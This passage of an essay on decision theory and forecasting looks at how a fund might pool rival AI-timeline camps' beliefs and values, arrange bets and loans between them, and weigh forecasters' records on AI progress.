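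Our fund therefore uses a linear pool for the date and a weighted average for the values. The advocacy group's results depend on a date the camps dispute, so the fund can turn the grant down even though the camps approve it. If the camps share all their values, the linear pool still preserves every unanimous choice, as in the proof above.

However, even agreement on probabilities can be misleading. Mongin imagines two people who each draw a ball from an urn, put it back and tell nobody what they saw. Suppose a tenth of the balls are white and the rest are black. Someone who draws a white ball gives a 10% chance that the number of white balls drawn is even, because that would require the other person to have drawn white too. If both people answer 10%, the linear pool is also 10%. But they would both give that answer only if both balls were white, so the number is certainly even. The problem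 disappears once the two hear each other's answers and revise their own, which is a good reason for a fund to have its camps exchange evidence before pooling.

*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) keeps even less of the Pareto principle, partly because of cases like this one. Everyone might agree that leaving the European Union harms the British economy, some because they think government advisers said so and were right, and others because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong. Dietrich's minimal Pareto condition therefore applies only when the members give the same probability to every event, including the events their reasons depend on.

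Dietrich adds two requirements. One is a version of external Bayesianity for preferences instead of probabilities. The other is continuity, which means that small changes in the members' preferences never make the group's preferences jump. The only rules that meet all three conditions combine values linearly and beliefs with the logarithmic pool.

| Condition | When a unanimous judgment binds the group | What follows |
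|---|---|---|
| Standard Pareto | Always | One member dictates if beliefs and values both differ |
| Restricted Pareto (Gilboa and colleagues) | When members agree on the probabilities of the outcomes of the options they are comparing | Linear pool of beliefs, linear combination of values |
| Minimal Pareto (Dietrich) | When members agree on the probability of every event | With Bayesian updating and continuity: logarithmic pool of beliefs, linear combination of values |

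Dietrich's example of two men considering a duel shows that the order of pooling and updating can reverse a decision. Everyone learns that the second man doesn't have the better weapon. With linear pooling, the group rates the duel at +0.08 and approves it if they pool first, but rates it at −0.19 and refuses it if they update first. With logarithmic pooling, the rating is +0.01 in either order.

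The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two possible states of the world, so a fund can't use it to choose how to pool answers about only whether AI will arrive early or late. With two states, the only thing anyone can learn is the answer itself, and every pool handles that correctly. The theorem does apply once the fund also considers whether a particular report will appear, because there are then four states.

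Dietrich's approach seems to give up too much when camps share the same values, because Minimal Pareto still lets the fund override a choice that every camp supports. Dietrich also considers only rules that depend on the members' current preferences. That excludes a linear pool whose weights change to reward good predictions, which would also update consistently.

Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, object to using one theorem to settle how to combine both beliefs and values, because the first is a question about knowledge and the second is a question about ethics. They give a separate Pareto condition for each. A fund could likewise weight its camps separately for beliefs and values. Suppose camp B has the better forecasting record but its donors gave only a third of the money. The fund could give camp B 70% of the weight when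 it pools dates and a third when it compares values. Bargaining over a single budget mixes beliefs and values.

### Advisers who give ranges

Researchers have recently studied whether the conflict eases when advisers give a range of probabilities instead of one number. An adviser with a range prefers one grant to another only if it looks at least as good at every probability in the range, and otherwise withholds judgment. An earlier theorem by Danan and three colleagues suggested that the conflict might ease. If camp A accepts anything from 40% to 90% and camp B anything from 5% to 50%, a fund that uses only probabilities between 40% and 50% can obey the Pareto principle without ignoring either camp.

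In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2025) shows how fragile this is. Nakamura lets advisers treat some probabilities as more plausible than others, as most people do. The group then has to ignore someone unless there is a probability that all of them consider most plausible. Overlapping ranges don't help if camp A's best guess is 80% and camp B's is 10%. Even best guesses of 50% and 51% would be too far apart if each camp also has some outcome that only it cares about.

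Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, find spurious unanimity even between people with identical probability ranges. In their example, a reform would give Ann +30 in one case and −70 in the other, and Bob the reverse. Both politicians consider any probability from 20% to 80% plausible for each case. Neither will call the status quo at least as good as the reform, because the reform is worth +10 to each of them if their favourable case has an 80% probability. If the group also withholds that judgment, it can't prefer the status quo, even though the reform loses 40 in total in either case.

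Their solution is to count such agreement only where people's values match. For each combination of probabilities the advisers find plausible, the group must then keep at least one weighted average. If camp A accepts 60–80% and camp B 20–30%, the fund's own range must include some number from 30% to 60%, so it can't plan on 80% alone, even though camp A finds that figure plausible. If returns are constant, a fund that used the whole range from 30% to 60% could still approve the whistleblower defense fund, which does at least as well as fast or slow work throughout that range. It couldn't rank fast work against slow work without narrowing the range.

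### A test for the funder

Before choosing a method, a funder can check whether the camps would still disagree about grants if they agreed on the date. It could have both camps rank the same ten proposals twice, first supposing that transformative AI arrives in 2030 and then supposing 2045. If the two camps' rankings are close both times, the camps differ mainly about timelines. The funder can then use a linear pool and focus on choosing the weights.

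If the rankings differ, the funder should find out why. Camp B might rank a project low because it doubts the team could do the work. This is another factual disagreement, so the funder can pool the camps' estimates. Or Camp B might agree about what the project would achieve but not want that outcome. In that case the camps' values differ, and separate budgets and trades become much more attractive.

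The funder has to ask advisers about their probabilities and values separately, because the spending they recommend doesn't reveal either. An adviser who gives early arrival an 80% chance and values success equally in both worlds would put $80 million into fast work. An adviser who gives it a 50% chance but thinks success is worth four times as much in an early world would recommend the same amount.

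Where values differ, the funder should check even a grant that every camp approves. It can ask each camp which arrival date would make that camp regret the grant. If the camps name opposite dates, the funder should add up the gains and losses for each date before it pays. For the advocacy group, camp A would name a late date and camp B an early one, and losses would exceed gains for both dates.

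## Bets and loans between timeline camps

The deals described so far mostly fix the spending before anyone learns which camp has the better forecast. The camps can also agree to let the division of the money depend on what happens. Each camp accepts less in the cases it thinks unlikely in return for more in the cases it expects, so each thinks it has gained.

### Fifty million dollars and a signal

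Suppose the fund spends $50 million now and holds the other $50 million until June 2029, when it will check for an agreed signal that transformative AI is close. Camp A gives the signal a 70% chance of appearing, and camp B gives it 20%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each camp cares only about how much of the money it controls. This is roughly true if the camps have different values, or if each trusts only its own choice of projects.

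An even split would guarantee each camp $25 million. Suppose instead that camp A gets the whole $50 million if the signal appears and camp B gets it if the signal doesn't. Camp A then expects 0.7 × $50 million = $35 million and camp B expects 0.8 × $50 million = $40 million, for a combined $75 million from a $50 million pot.

Few camps would risk ending up with nothing. If each camp values its budget logarithmically, the best contract is a smaller bet. With equal weights, it divides the pot in proportion to the probability each camp gave to what happened. Camp A gets 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2), or 78%, if the signal appears, and 0.3/(0.3 + 0.8), or 27%, if it doesn't.

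| | Signal appears | No signal | The camp's own expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp A | $39 million | $14 million | $31 million |
| Camp B | $11 million | $36 million | $31 million |

Allowing for the risk, each camp likes this contract about as much as a certain $28 or $29 million.

The fund could run the contract as a betting pool, as racetracks do. Each camp divides a $25 million stake between the two outcomes according to its own probabilities. Camp A puts $17.5 million on the signal and $7.5 million against it, while camp B puts $5 million on it and $20 million against. The fund then divides the whole pot between the camps in proportion to what each staked on the outcome that occurred, which gives the figures in the table.

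### Wagers and loans

A wager is a deal in which two parties agree how to divide money and how to change that division when they learn something new. In a bet, the simplest kind, donors who focus on global health might give part of their budget now to donors who focus on catastrophic risks from AI. If AI doesn't then progress rapidly, the second group gives back a larger amount later.

A wager can also work as insurance. Camp A might pay camp B $4 million now for a promise of $15 million if the signal appears, because camp A would then need a lot of money quickly. Camp B gives the signal a 20% chance, so it expects the promise to cost 0.2 × 15 = $3 million and gains too.

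A third kind of wager does not require the camps to disagree. If each camp could use extra money especially well in a different situation, both might want a bet that pays whichever camp turns out to need the money more.

Loans don't require disagreement either, only that the camps need money at different times. Camp A may need to hire lawyers this year, while camp B's research institute can't use its money until it has found a director. Camp B can lend the money and get it back when the institute is ready. A less obvious risk for the lender is that its future budget may shrink if the fund sets budgets by past results, since a camp that lent its money for five years will have little to show.

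### Why efficient agreements reward the better predictor

Critch and Russell prove that parties with different beliefs must build something like a bet into any efficient long-term agreement. They imagine Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green, but neither cares about the color. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split.

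A robot that looks at the cake and then maximizes a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's interests can't give both of them 27. It has to change the weights according to what it sees. In the general theorem, an efficient agreement between our two camps always chooses the plan x that maximizes

w_A × P_A(E) × U_A(x given E) + w_B × P_B(E) × U_B(x given E)

As before, P_A(E) is the probability that camp A gave in advance to the evidence seen so far, and U_A is camp A's expected value for the plan. If the signal appears, equal weights become 0.7 and 0.2, or 78% and 22% after rescaling.

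The arithmetic is the same as for reweighting a linear pool, but the consequences are larger. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) stresses that the party who predicted better gains influence over the goals as well as the forecasts. Such an agreement works as if one hidden fact determined both how the world behaves and what is worth wanting. Critch calls that fact a fiction, and a good forecast about AI doesn't show that a camp has better values. If camp B also funded work on farm animals, its wrong forecast about AI would reduce the money for that work.

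The theorem's assumption that the camps have finished learning from each other is especially important for a bet. If camp B has evidence that camp A hasn't seen, its eagerness to bet should make camp A suspicious. If the camps exchanged evidence and moved to 50% and 40%, each would expect only $25.3 million from the contract, barely more than from an even split. A fund should therefore have its camps share their evidence before they bet, even though this will make the bet look less attractive.

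Critch also warns that parties may misreport their beliefs. In our contract, a camp gains by hiding how strongly it disagrees. If camp A claims 51% instead of 70%, it gets $36 million if the signal appears and $19 million if it doesn't. By its own probabilities, that is as good as getting 19% more than an even split, compared with 14% more if it tells the truth. In a linear pool, by contrast, advisers gain by exaggerating their disagreement.

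### Whether the gains are real

The two camps can't both be right to expect $31 million from a $50 million pot. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that such gains don't justify a trade the way ordinary gains do. If Alice prefers apples, Bob prefers bananas and they swap, both are better off. But suppose Ann and Bill each bet a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the probability is 2/3, and Bill thinks it is 1/3. Both expect to gain only because at least one of them has the wrong probability.

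Their no-betting condition adds a requirement to the usual Pareto improvement. There must be some probability that, if everyone involved believed it, would still lead them all to prefer the deal. None of them has to actually hold that probability. A pure bet, which turns certain holdings into risky ones, never meets this condition. Our contract fails it because camp A prefers the contract to a certain $25 million only if the probability of the signal is above 58%, and camp B only if it is below 32%. This problem is related to spurious unanimity.

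People can disagree and still pass the test. In another of their examples, Agnes has an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeded and lose a $1 million investment if it failed. Agnes puts the chance of success at 90% but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry, an investor, puts it at 30% and offers the $1 million for half the profit. Both would want this deal at either probability, so it doesn't depend on their disagreement.

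Some conditional deals between timeline camps pass for a similar reason. Suppose camp A can do twice as much good with a dollar if the signal appears, because urgent projects become possible, and camp B can do twice as much if it doesn't. Under a winner-takes-all deal, A gets all the money if the signal appears and B gets it all otherwise. Ignoring risk, A prefers this to an even split if the signal's chance is above 1 in 3, and B prefers it if the chance is below 2 in 3. If both camps put the chance at 50%, both would want the deal because it moves money to where it is more useful, so it isn't just a bet.

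The no-betting condition allows the other deals, but a funder can't defend them by pointing out that both camps agreed. A funder can still defend a bet because it rewards accuracy. Suppose the funder thinks each camp is equally likely to have the right model, and so gives the signal a 45% chance. Each camp then gets $25 million on average, the same as from an even split. But whichever camp has the right model gets $31 million on average. The contract therefore moves about $6 million to the camp that understands AI better, and the funder benefits if that camp also spends the money better.

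This argument seems right to me only for a funder that cares about results and can tolerate some bad luck, because one signal is weak evidence. Even if camp B's model is right, the signal has a 1 in 5 chance of appearing, which would leave camp B with $11 million. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky lost two bets of several thousand dollars that he made in 2016, one against the program AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and the other against Donald Trump winning the presidency. Forecasters with excellent records had taken the same side. A fund could reduce the role of luck by checking several smaller signals over the years instead of relying on one.

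### Paying the short-timeline camp first

Our contract has a serious flaw for camp A. Camp A gives transformative AI an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2031, so money it receives in mid-2029 may have only two and a half years to do any good. Money that arrives after transformative AI would be worth little or nothing to it. Such a camp wants to receive money now and repay it later if its forecast turns out to be wrong.

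The economist Bryan Caplan made a bet like this with Yudkowsky in 2017. Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200 if AI hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030 (Caplan 2017). *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026) states the principle that the optimist pays the pessimist in advance, and announces a similar bet with Greg Colbourn, a donor who supports the campaign group PauseAI.

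Colbourn had already made larger deals of the same kind. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024), a donor to animal charities gave PauseAI €10,000 in return for a later payment that could go to animal welfare. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) describes a $5,000 gift to PauseAI US on similar terms. All the repayments in the table below rise with inflation, and the last column gives the implied interest rate.

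| Parties | Paid at the start | Paid back | Nothing is due if | Real interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | $100 | $200 in 2030 | Uncontrolled AI has ended the world | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn | €10,000 | €20,000 in January 2028 | Neither Colbourn nor any heir is alive at the end of 2027 | 21% |
| bruce and Colbourn | $5,000 | $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028 | The population has fallen to 1 billion or less | 21% |
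| Caplan and Colbourn | $250 | $500 in 2030 | The world has ended, as in the 2017 bet | Over 18% |

These bets are about extinction, which is much narrower than transformative AI. In a comment on the 2017 post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the deal differed from any other loan, since nobody repays loans after the end of the world. Our fund's contract would have to differ from an ordinary loan, because transformative AI could arrive and leave every lender alive and wanting to be paid. The contract therefore has to say that the arrival of transformative AI cancels the debt.

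Suppose camp B lends camp A $10 million now, and camp A agrees to repay $20 million from its 2032 budget if transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2031. Camp A thinks there is a 20% chance it will have to repay, so its expected repayment is $4 million. Camp B puts that chance at 90%, so it expects to receive $18 million. If camp B instead invested the $10 million at the 5% real return that Grilo assumed, it would have about $12.8 million after five years. If each camp finds a dollar as useful in 2032 as it is now, provided AI hasn't arrived, both gain from any repayment between about $14 million and $50 million.

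The deal fails if camp A can borrow more cheaply elsewhere. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that real interest rates would be high if markets expected transformative AI soon. They found that rates were too low to fit timelines of under ten years, so anyone who thought the markets were wrong could borrow cheaply. If camp A could get an ordinary loan at 5%, it would owe $12.8 million in 2032 and wouldn't pay camp B more than that, but camp B wants at least $14 million.

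Commenters on Grilo's post made the same objection to Colbourn's side of the bet. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to someone without a stable income, and that he was betting mainly to show how seriously he took the risk. A high interest rate in a public bet may therefore reflect the value of publicity as much as anyone's timeline. Camps inside a fund usually can't borrow from a bank on their own, so they have a better reason to borrow from each other.

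Some bettors don't insist on being paid first. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sets out terms agreed in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person grows by at least 15% in a year by the end of 2033. At those odds, their side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who gives such growth more than a 20% chance. But someone who expected money to be only half as useful after the growth began would need to give it more than a 33% chance. A funder therefore can't work out exactly what bettors believe from the odds they accept.

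### Choosing a signal

A signal that sounds natural may be too vague to use in a contract. Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares “AGI Era” With Astra Launch* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence. If our fund had written "artificial general intelligence" into its contract, camp A could have demanded the money that day, and camp B would have refused.

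The terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) are a good example of precision. They specify the official data series and measure growth against the highest previous level, so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The population figure includes only humans, in case official statistics ever count AI systems as people. If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the government's third estimate, and later revisions don't change the result.

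But growth of 15% may come only after AI has transformed the economy, which is too late for a fund that wants to move money beforehand. The fund needs an earlier signal, and earlier signals are less conclusive. In 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet that no more than one of seven milestones would occur by 2026. The milestones included high scores on mathematics and programming tests, a robot that could wash and put away dishes, and a very large training run. Barnett and Besiroglu had both conceded by December 2023. In a retrospective comment, Barnett said the milestones were poor predictions and that anyone familiar with the tests could have seen this. Barnett had also seen a huge gap between doing well on such tests and reshaping the economy, so even a clear result didn't settle the question people cared about.

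A critic noticed another problem with the offer, which was a response to someone who gave dangerously capable AI more than a 30% chance of arriving within a few years. The longer version of the bet, which ran to 2030, was worth taking only for someone who thought the milestones at least 75% likely, so a person could easily hold the 30% view and turn it down. Our fund should ask both camps for their probabilities before it picks a signal, and prefer one where their probabilities differ widely and both agree that it would be evidence about when such AI will arrive.

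Combining several measures makes a signal less sensitive to one unusual figure. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. They defined a crash as at least two of three events: OpenAI's annual revenue below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's below $400 million, and Nvidia's quarterly data center revenue below $8.5 billion.

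The alternative is to let someone judge the outcome. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Caplan is the judge and promises to count strange production that official statistics miss, such as factories that AI systems build in space. A judge can handle cases that nobody foresaw, but few camps would let their opponents decide who gets $50 million, so the fund should name an outsider as judge before it knows the result.

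### Making the loser pay

Critch and Russell say that an efficient contract can help only if the parties remain willing to uphold it after its bets are settled. The losing camp will often have a respectable reason to back out. If camp A owes camp B $20 million in 2032 and a dangerous pandemic has just begun, camp A may sincerely believe that fighting the pandemic is more important than paying.

A short-timeline camp is also most likely to run out of money when it has to pay. If AI progress stalls, donors who gave because they expected it may stop giving. A commenter on the 2017 post similarly suggested that Yudkowsky's ability to repay might depend on how the case for AI risk held up. Someone who expects the world to end in four years also has a reason to spend everything now and worry about the debt only if the world survives. Colbourn rejected that attitude, but a lender can't be sure that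 other borrowers will.

Most of the real bets rely on reputation. The parties to the growth bet put no money aside and call their agreement an honor commitment. A borrower could put up security, but locking away €20,000 to receive €10,000 defeats the purpose, since the borrower could have given €10,000 to PauseAI without any bet. A commenter on Grilo's post wanted to use a house as security. Colbourn had heard from someone who had consulted a lawyer that the courts wouldn't enforce such a contract. bruce published a legal template for this reason, but didn't promise that it would hold up in court.

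A central funder can avoid most of these difficulties. Camp A can pledge its 2032 budget, which it thinks it will probably never need, and still spend all of the borrowed money now. If the debt falls due, the fund moves $20 million to camp B without waiting for camp A to pay. This works only if the fund still has income in 2032 and its managers keep to the rule. They may be tempted to break it, especially if camp A has a good emergency project and camp B doesn't.

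Camp A, which expects short timelines, might care more about getting experienced people onto urgent projects than about getting money. It could ask camp B's researchers to work on those projects until the end of 2031. In return, if transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, camp A's researchers would spend the next five years on camp B's projects. The fund can withhold a camp's budget if it breaks its promise, but it can't make the researchers stay.

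## Which method tracks the truth

Transformative AI will arrive at most once, so nobody can test which method leads to better spending over many arrivals. Researchers have instead tested pooling formulas on questions about elections, wars, prices and technology whose answers are now known. A funder can learn a good deal from these tests about how to weight its advisers, but less about which formula suits a single question whose answer may be years away.

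### Tests on human forecasters

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested a formula on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The formula averages the forecasters' log-odds, then multiplies the average by a single number to correct for probabilities that are too close to 50%. It was more accurate than several widely used formulas. In the same data, the plain logarithmic pool was also more accurate than the average probability and the median.

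A later comparison covered 847 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, where a typical question had about 78 forecasters. The table shows the average log loss across the questions. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the pool's probability for the actual outcome, so lower is better.

| Pool | All forecasts count equally | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability (linear pool) | 0.438 | 0.392 |
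| Median | 0.417 | 0.380 |
| Geometric mean of odds (logarithmic pool) | 0.409 | 0.370 |

For a fund with logarithmic returns and f = s, lowering the log loss by 0.01 is worth as much as increasing the budget by 1%. On these questions, switching from the linear to the logarithmic pool was worth 2–3% of the budget, and giving recent forecasts more weight was worth 4–5%. Metaculus's own formula, which also favored people with good records, scored 0.359 on the 722 questions where it was available, but it later lost its lead.

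### Extremizing

The correction that Satopää and colleagues used is called extremizing. It pushes a pooled forecast away from 50% by multiplying its log-odds by a factor d greater than 1:

extremized log-odds = d × pooled log-odds

The usual reason for doing this is that forecasters hold different evidence. If ten people each say 60% based on ten separate clues, someone who knew all ten clues would be much more confident than 60%. If all ten read the same newspaper article, 60% is still the right answer. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out the two extreme cases for a pair of advisers. A factor of 1 is right if both have the same evidence, and a factor of 2 is right if their evidence is independent and both started at 50%.

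Extremizing has a mixed record on Metaculus. The first four rows of this table come from 899 questions and the last from the 847 above. Every method in the table gives recent forecasts more weight.

| Version of the logarithmic pool | Log loss |
|---|---|
| Not extremized | 0.370 |
| Factor of 1.55, chosen after the answers were known | 0.350 |
| Factor from a theorem by Neyman and Roughgarden, pushing away from 50% | 0.351 |
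| The same factor, pushing away from 36% | 0.340 |
| Factor of 2.5 | 0.386 |

A moderate factor helped, but a large one did harm. The best result also used the share of questions that turned out to be "yes", 36%, which no forecaster knew at the time. Part of the benefit may have been temporary, because Metaculus forecasters seem to have been underconfident before 2020 and less so afterwards. A factor fitted to the old questions could therefore overcorrect on new ones.

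For our fund, the starting point matters more than the factor. With a factor of 1.5, pushing the logarithmic pool of 40% away from 50% lowers the forecast to 35%. But if both camps would have said 20% before they looked at any evidence about AI, the fund should push away from 20%, which raises the forecast to 52%. On Metaculus, one can estimate the starting point from how often questions resolve "yes". There is no such record for transformative AI arriving within five years, so the fund would be choosing between $35 million and $52 million of fast work on the basis of a guess.

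### Tests on AI forecasters

Recent tests mostly use AI systems as the forecasters, because they can answer thousands of questions cheaply. Many use ForecastBench, a benchmark in which AI systems and people answer questions about future events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best systems now do about as well on it as superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

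Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested whether two weaker AI forecasters could together match a stronger one, using 70 forecasters from ForecastBench. They ran 16 overlapping comparisons, each with more than 1,000 shared questions, and combined pairs in a linear pool with weights learned on separate data. In 11 comparisons, some weaker pair did at least as well as the strongest single forecaster, and in all 16 a pair came within 5% of that forecaster's score. Learning the weights was important, but adding more forecasters didn't reliably help. A typical comparison had about 70 pairs to choose from, so a funder with only two camps may not do as well.

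*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives an even clearer example of the value of selection. Metaculus compared teams of AI forecasters with a team of ten professionals, on a scale where zero means the two sides did equally well. The team of the ten best AI forecasters scored −0.26, and the team of all 274 scored −12.08.

Evidence on the formula itself still favors the logarithmic pool. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) ran one AI forecaster five times per question and got better results on ForecastBench by averaging log-odds than by averaging probabilities. According to the paper, part of the gain comes from how the two methods handle failed runs. If four runs give 95% and the fifth finds nothing and gives 50%, the average probability drops by 9 points and the logarithmic pool by only 4. That is a good reason to use the logarithmic pool for repeated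 runs of one program, but it has little to do with two groups of people who have each thought about AI for years and disagree.

### From many short questions to one long one

Tammet and colleagues explain why testing will never identify a single best formula. They simulated situations in which they knew how each adviser had arrived at a number, and each formula gave the right answer in the situation that fits it. So a win for the logarithmic pool on Metaculus is evidence about how the estimates of Metaculus forecasters are related, and our two camps' estimates may be related differently. If the camps hold rival models of AI progress, the linear pool can still be the right choice.

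The tests also average over hundreds of questions, and on most of them the forecasters probably weren't as far apart as 80% and 10%. The choice of formula matters more when they are. If transformative AI arrives by the end of 2031, a fund that used the linear pool will have done as well as one with a 12% larger budget that used the logarithmic pool. If it arrives later, the logarithmic pool will have been better by 9%. An average advantage of 2% on other questions is therefore a weak reason to prefer either formula.

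Long horizons are a further difficulty. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covered about a million questions on four forecasting platforms, with horizons from hours to years. As EconoTimes reported in *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were consistently too high or too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) expresses doubt that good results on short, well-defined questions carry over to artificial general intelligence, where people dispute even what would count as an answer. Alexander (2026) likewise writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters match the best people on ordinary questions, but that nobody yet knows how quickly their skill declines on unusual ones.

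### How forecasters have done on AI

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts in several fields took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Four of the questions concerned AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual result.

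| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. A funder that had given the superforecasters extra weight because of their excellent general record would have made its AI forecast worse.

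Pooling couldn't have fixed this, because both groups erred in the same direction. The experts gave these four results an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%, and any weighted average has to lie between the two. Extremizing would have made the forecast worse, since an equal mix of the two averages is 17% and a factor of 1.5 lowers that to 9%. Across all 38 questions, taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, but the median didn't beat a simple program that extended the current trend.

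The institute's later panel of experts made similar errors. In a survey from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The superforecasters' median for this time horizon was 3.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the same experts' median year for artificial general intelligence, if it comes this century, was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. Both groups also expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, and the superforecasters had raised their forecasts about twice as much as the experts.

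Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, as what they expected in six months took six to eighteen. One of the largest errors was in mathematics, where the median estimate in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem around 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

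Todd predicted faster progress than most, but progress on several benchmarks was faster still. Todd blames the error on assuming that the faster trend that began in 2024 might fade, which led to a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Pooling two camps' forecasts produces a similar compromise, which was wrong here because the new trend continued.

The record on AI's effects outside the laboratory is more mixed. Most forecasters expected no large change in economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. But AI companies' revenue was much higher than even short-timeline forecasters expected. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, projected that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. So camp A can fairly claim the better record on capabilities,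 but there is much less evidence about how soon those capabilities will transform the world.

### How fast a record can separate the camps

Suppose the fund asks both camps about two near-term events. Camp A gives each a 70% chance and camp B gives each 20%. If both happen, and each camp treats the two as independent, the odds that camp A has the better model rise by a factor of

(0.7 / 0.2)² = 12.25

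Equal weights on the two camps become 92% and 8%, which would raise the linear pool from 45% to 75% even if neither camp changed its own number. If neither event happens, the odds shift by a factor of about 7 toward camp B. A fund can therefore learn more from two well-chosen questions than from any choice of formula.

But few pairs of events are independent. If both events are high scores, on different programming tests, camp A might give the second a 90% chance once the first has happened, and camp B 80%. The combined factor is then only 3.9. The 2022 tournament shows how misleading simple multiplication can be. If its four AI results are treated as independent, they favor the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. Yet the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, and participants' short-run accuracy had no significant correlation with their views on long-run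 risks.

A worse problem is that accurate short-term forecasts may not show whose timelines are right. In one survey, 421 people predicted AI's 2025 scores on five benchmarks, among other things. The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the benchmarks and 20 points too low on a test of hacking skill. People who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a likely reason. Some people, such as Erdil, expect rapid benchmark progress but still have long timelines, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to when AI will replace workers.

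We can put this into the calculation. Suppose camp B's members give five-sixths of their credence to the view that AI will improve slowly on benchmarks, which makes each event 10% likely. They give the other sixth to Erdil's view, which makes each event 70% likely, just as camp A thinks. Their overall probability for each event is still 20%. If both events happen, camp A's probability for the pair was 0.49 and camp B's was

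5/6 × 0.1² + 1/6 × 0.7² = 0.09

The odds then shift by a factor of 5.4 instead of 12. Almost all of camp B's remaining credence is now on Erdil's view, so a third success of the same kind would shift the odds by only another 9%. Camp B would have learned that it was wrong about benchmarks, but it could still consistently assign early arrival a 10% probability.

The fund should therefore also ask about events that the Erdil view makes unlikely, such as AI doing a large share of office work without supervision, or a large speedup in an AI company's research, as measured by an outside evaluator. The camps could choose the questions together, as in an adversarial collaboration, and write down beforehand what each result would imply about the arrival date. Such questions often take years to resolve. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that of 111 questions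 about AI that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, 69 had clear answers by June 2023. A fund that has to commit most of its money by 2029 can't wait that long for a track record.

It also has to avoid a bias in favor of camp A. If ten milestones all have a deadline at the end of 2031, some may have happened by 2028, but none can have failed, so a funder that scored only the settled questions would find camp A right every time. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measures this effect in 435,259 Metaculus forecasts on 2,018 events. Adding just 35 events that had happened before their deadlines made "yes" outcomes 1.47 percentage points more frequent for any given forecast. The fund can avoid this bias by waiting until each question's deadline to score it, even if the event happens earlier.

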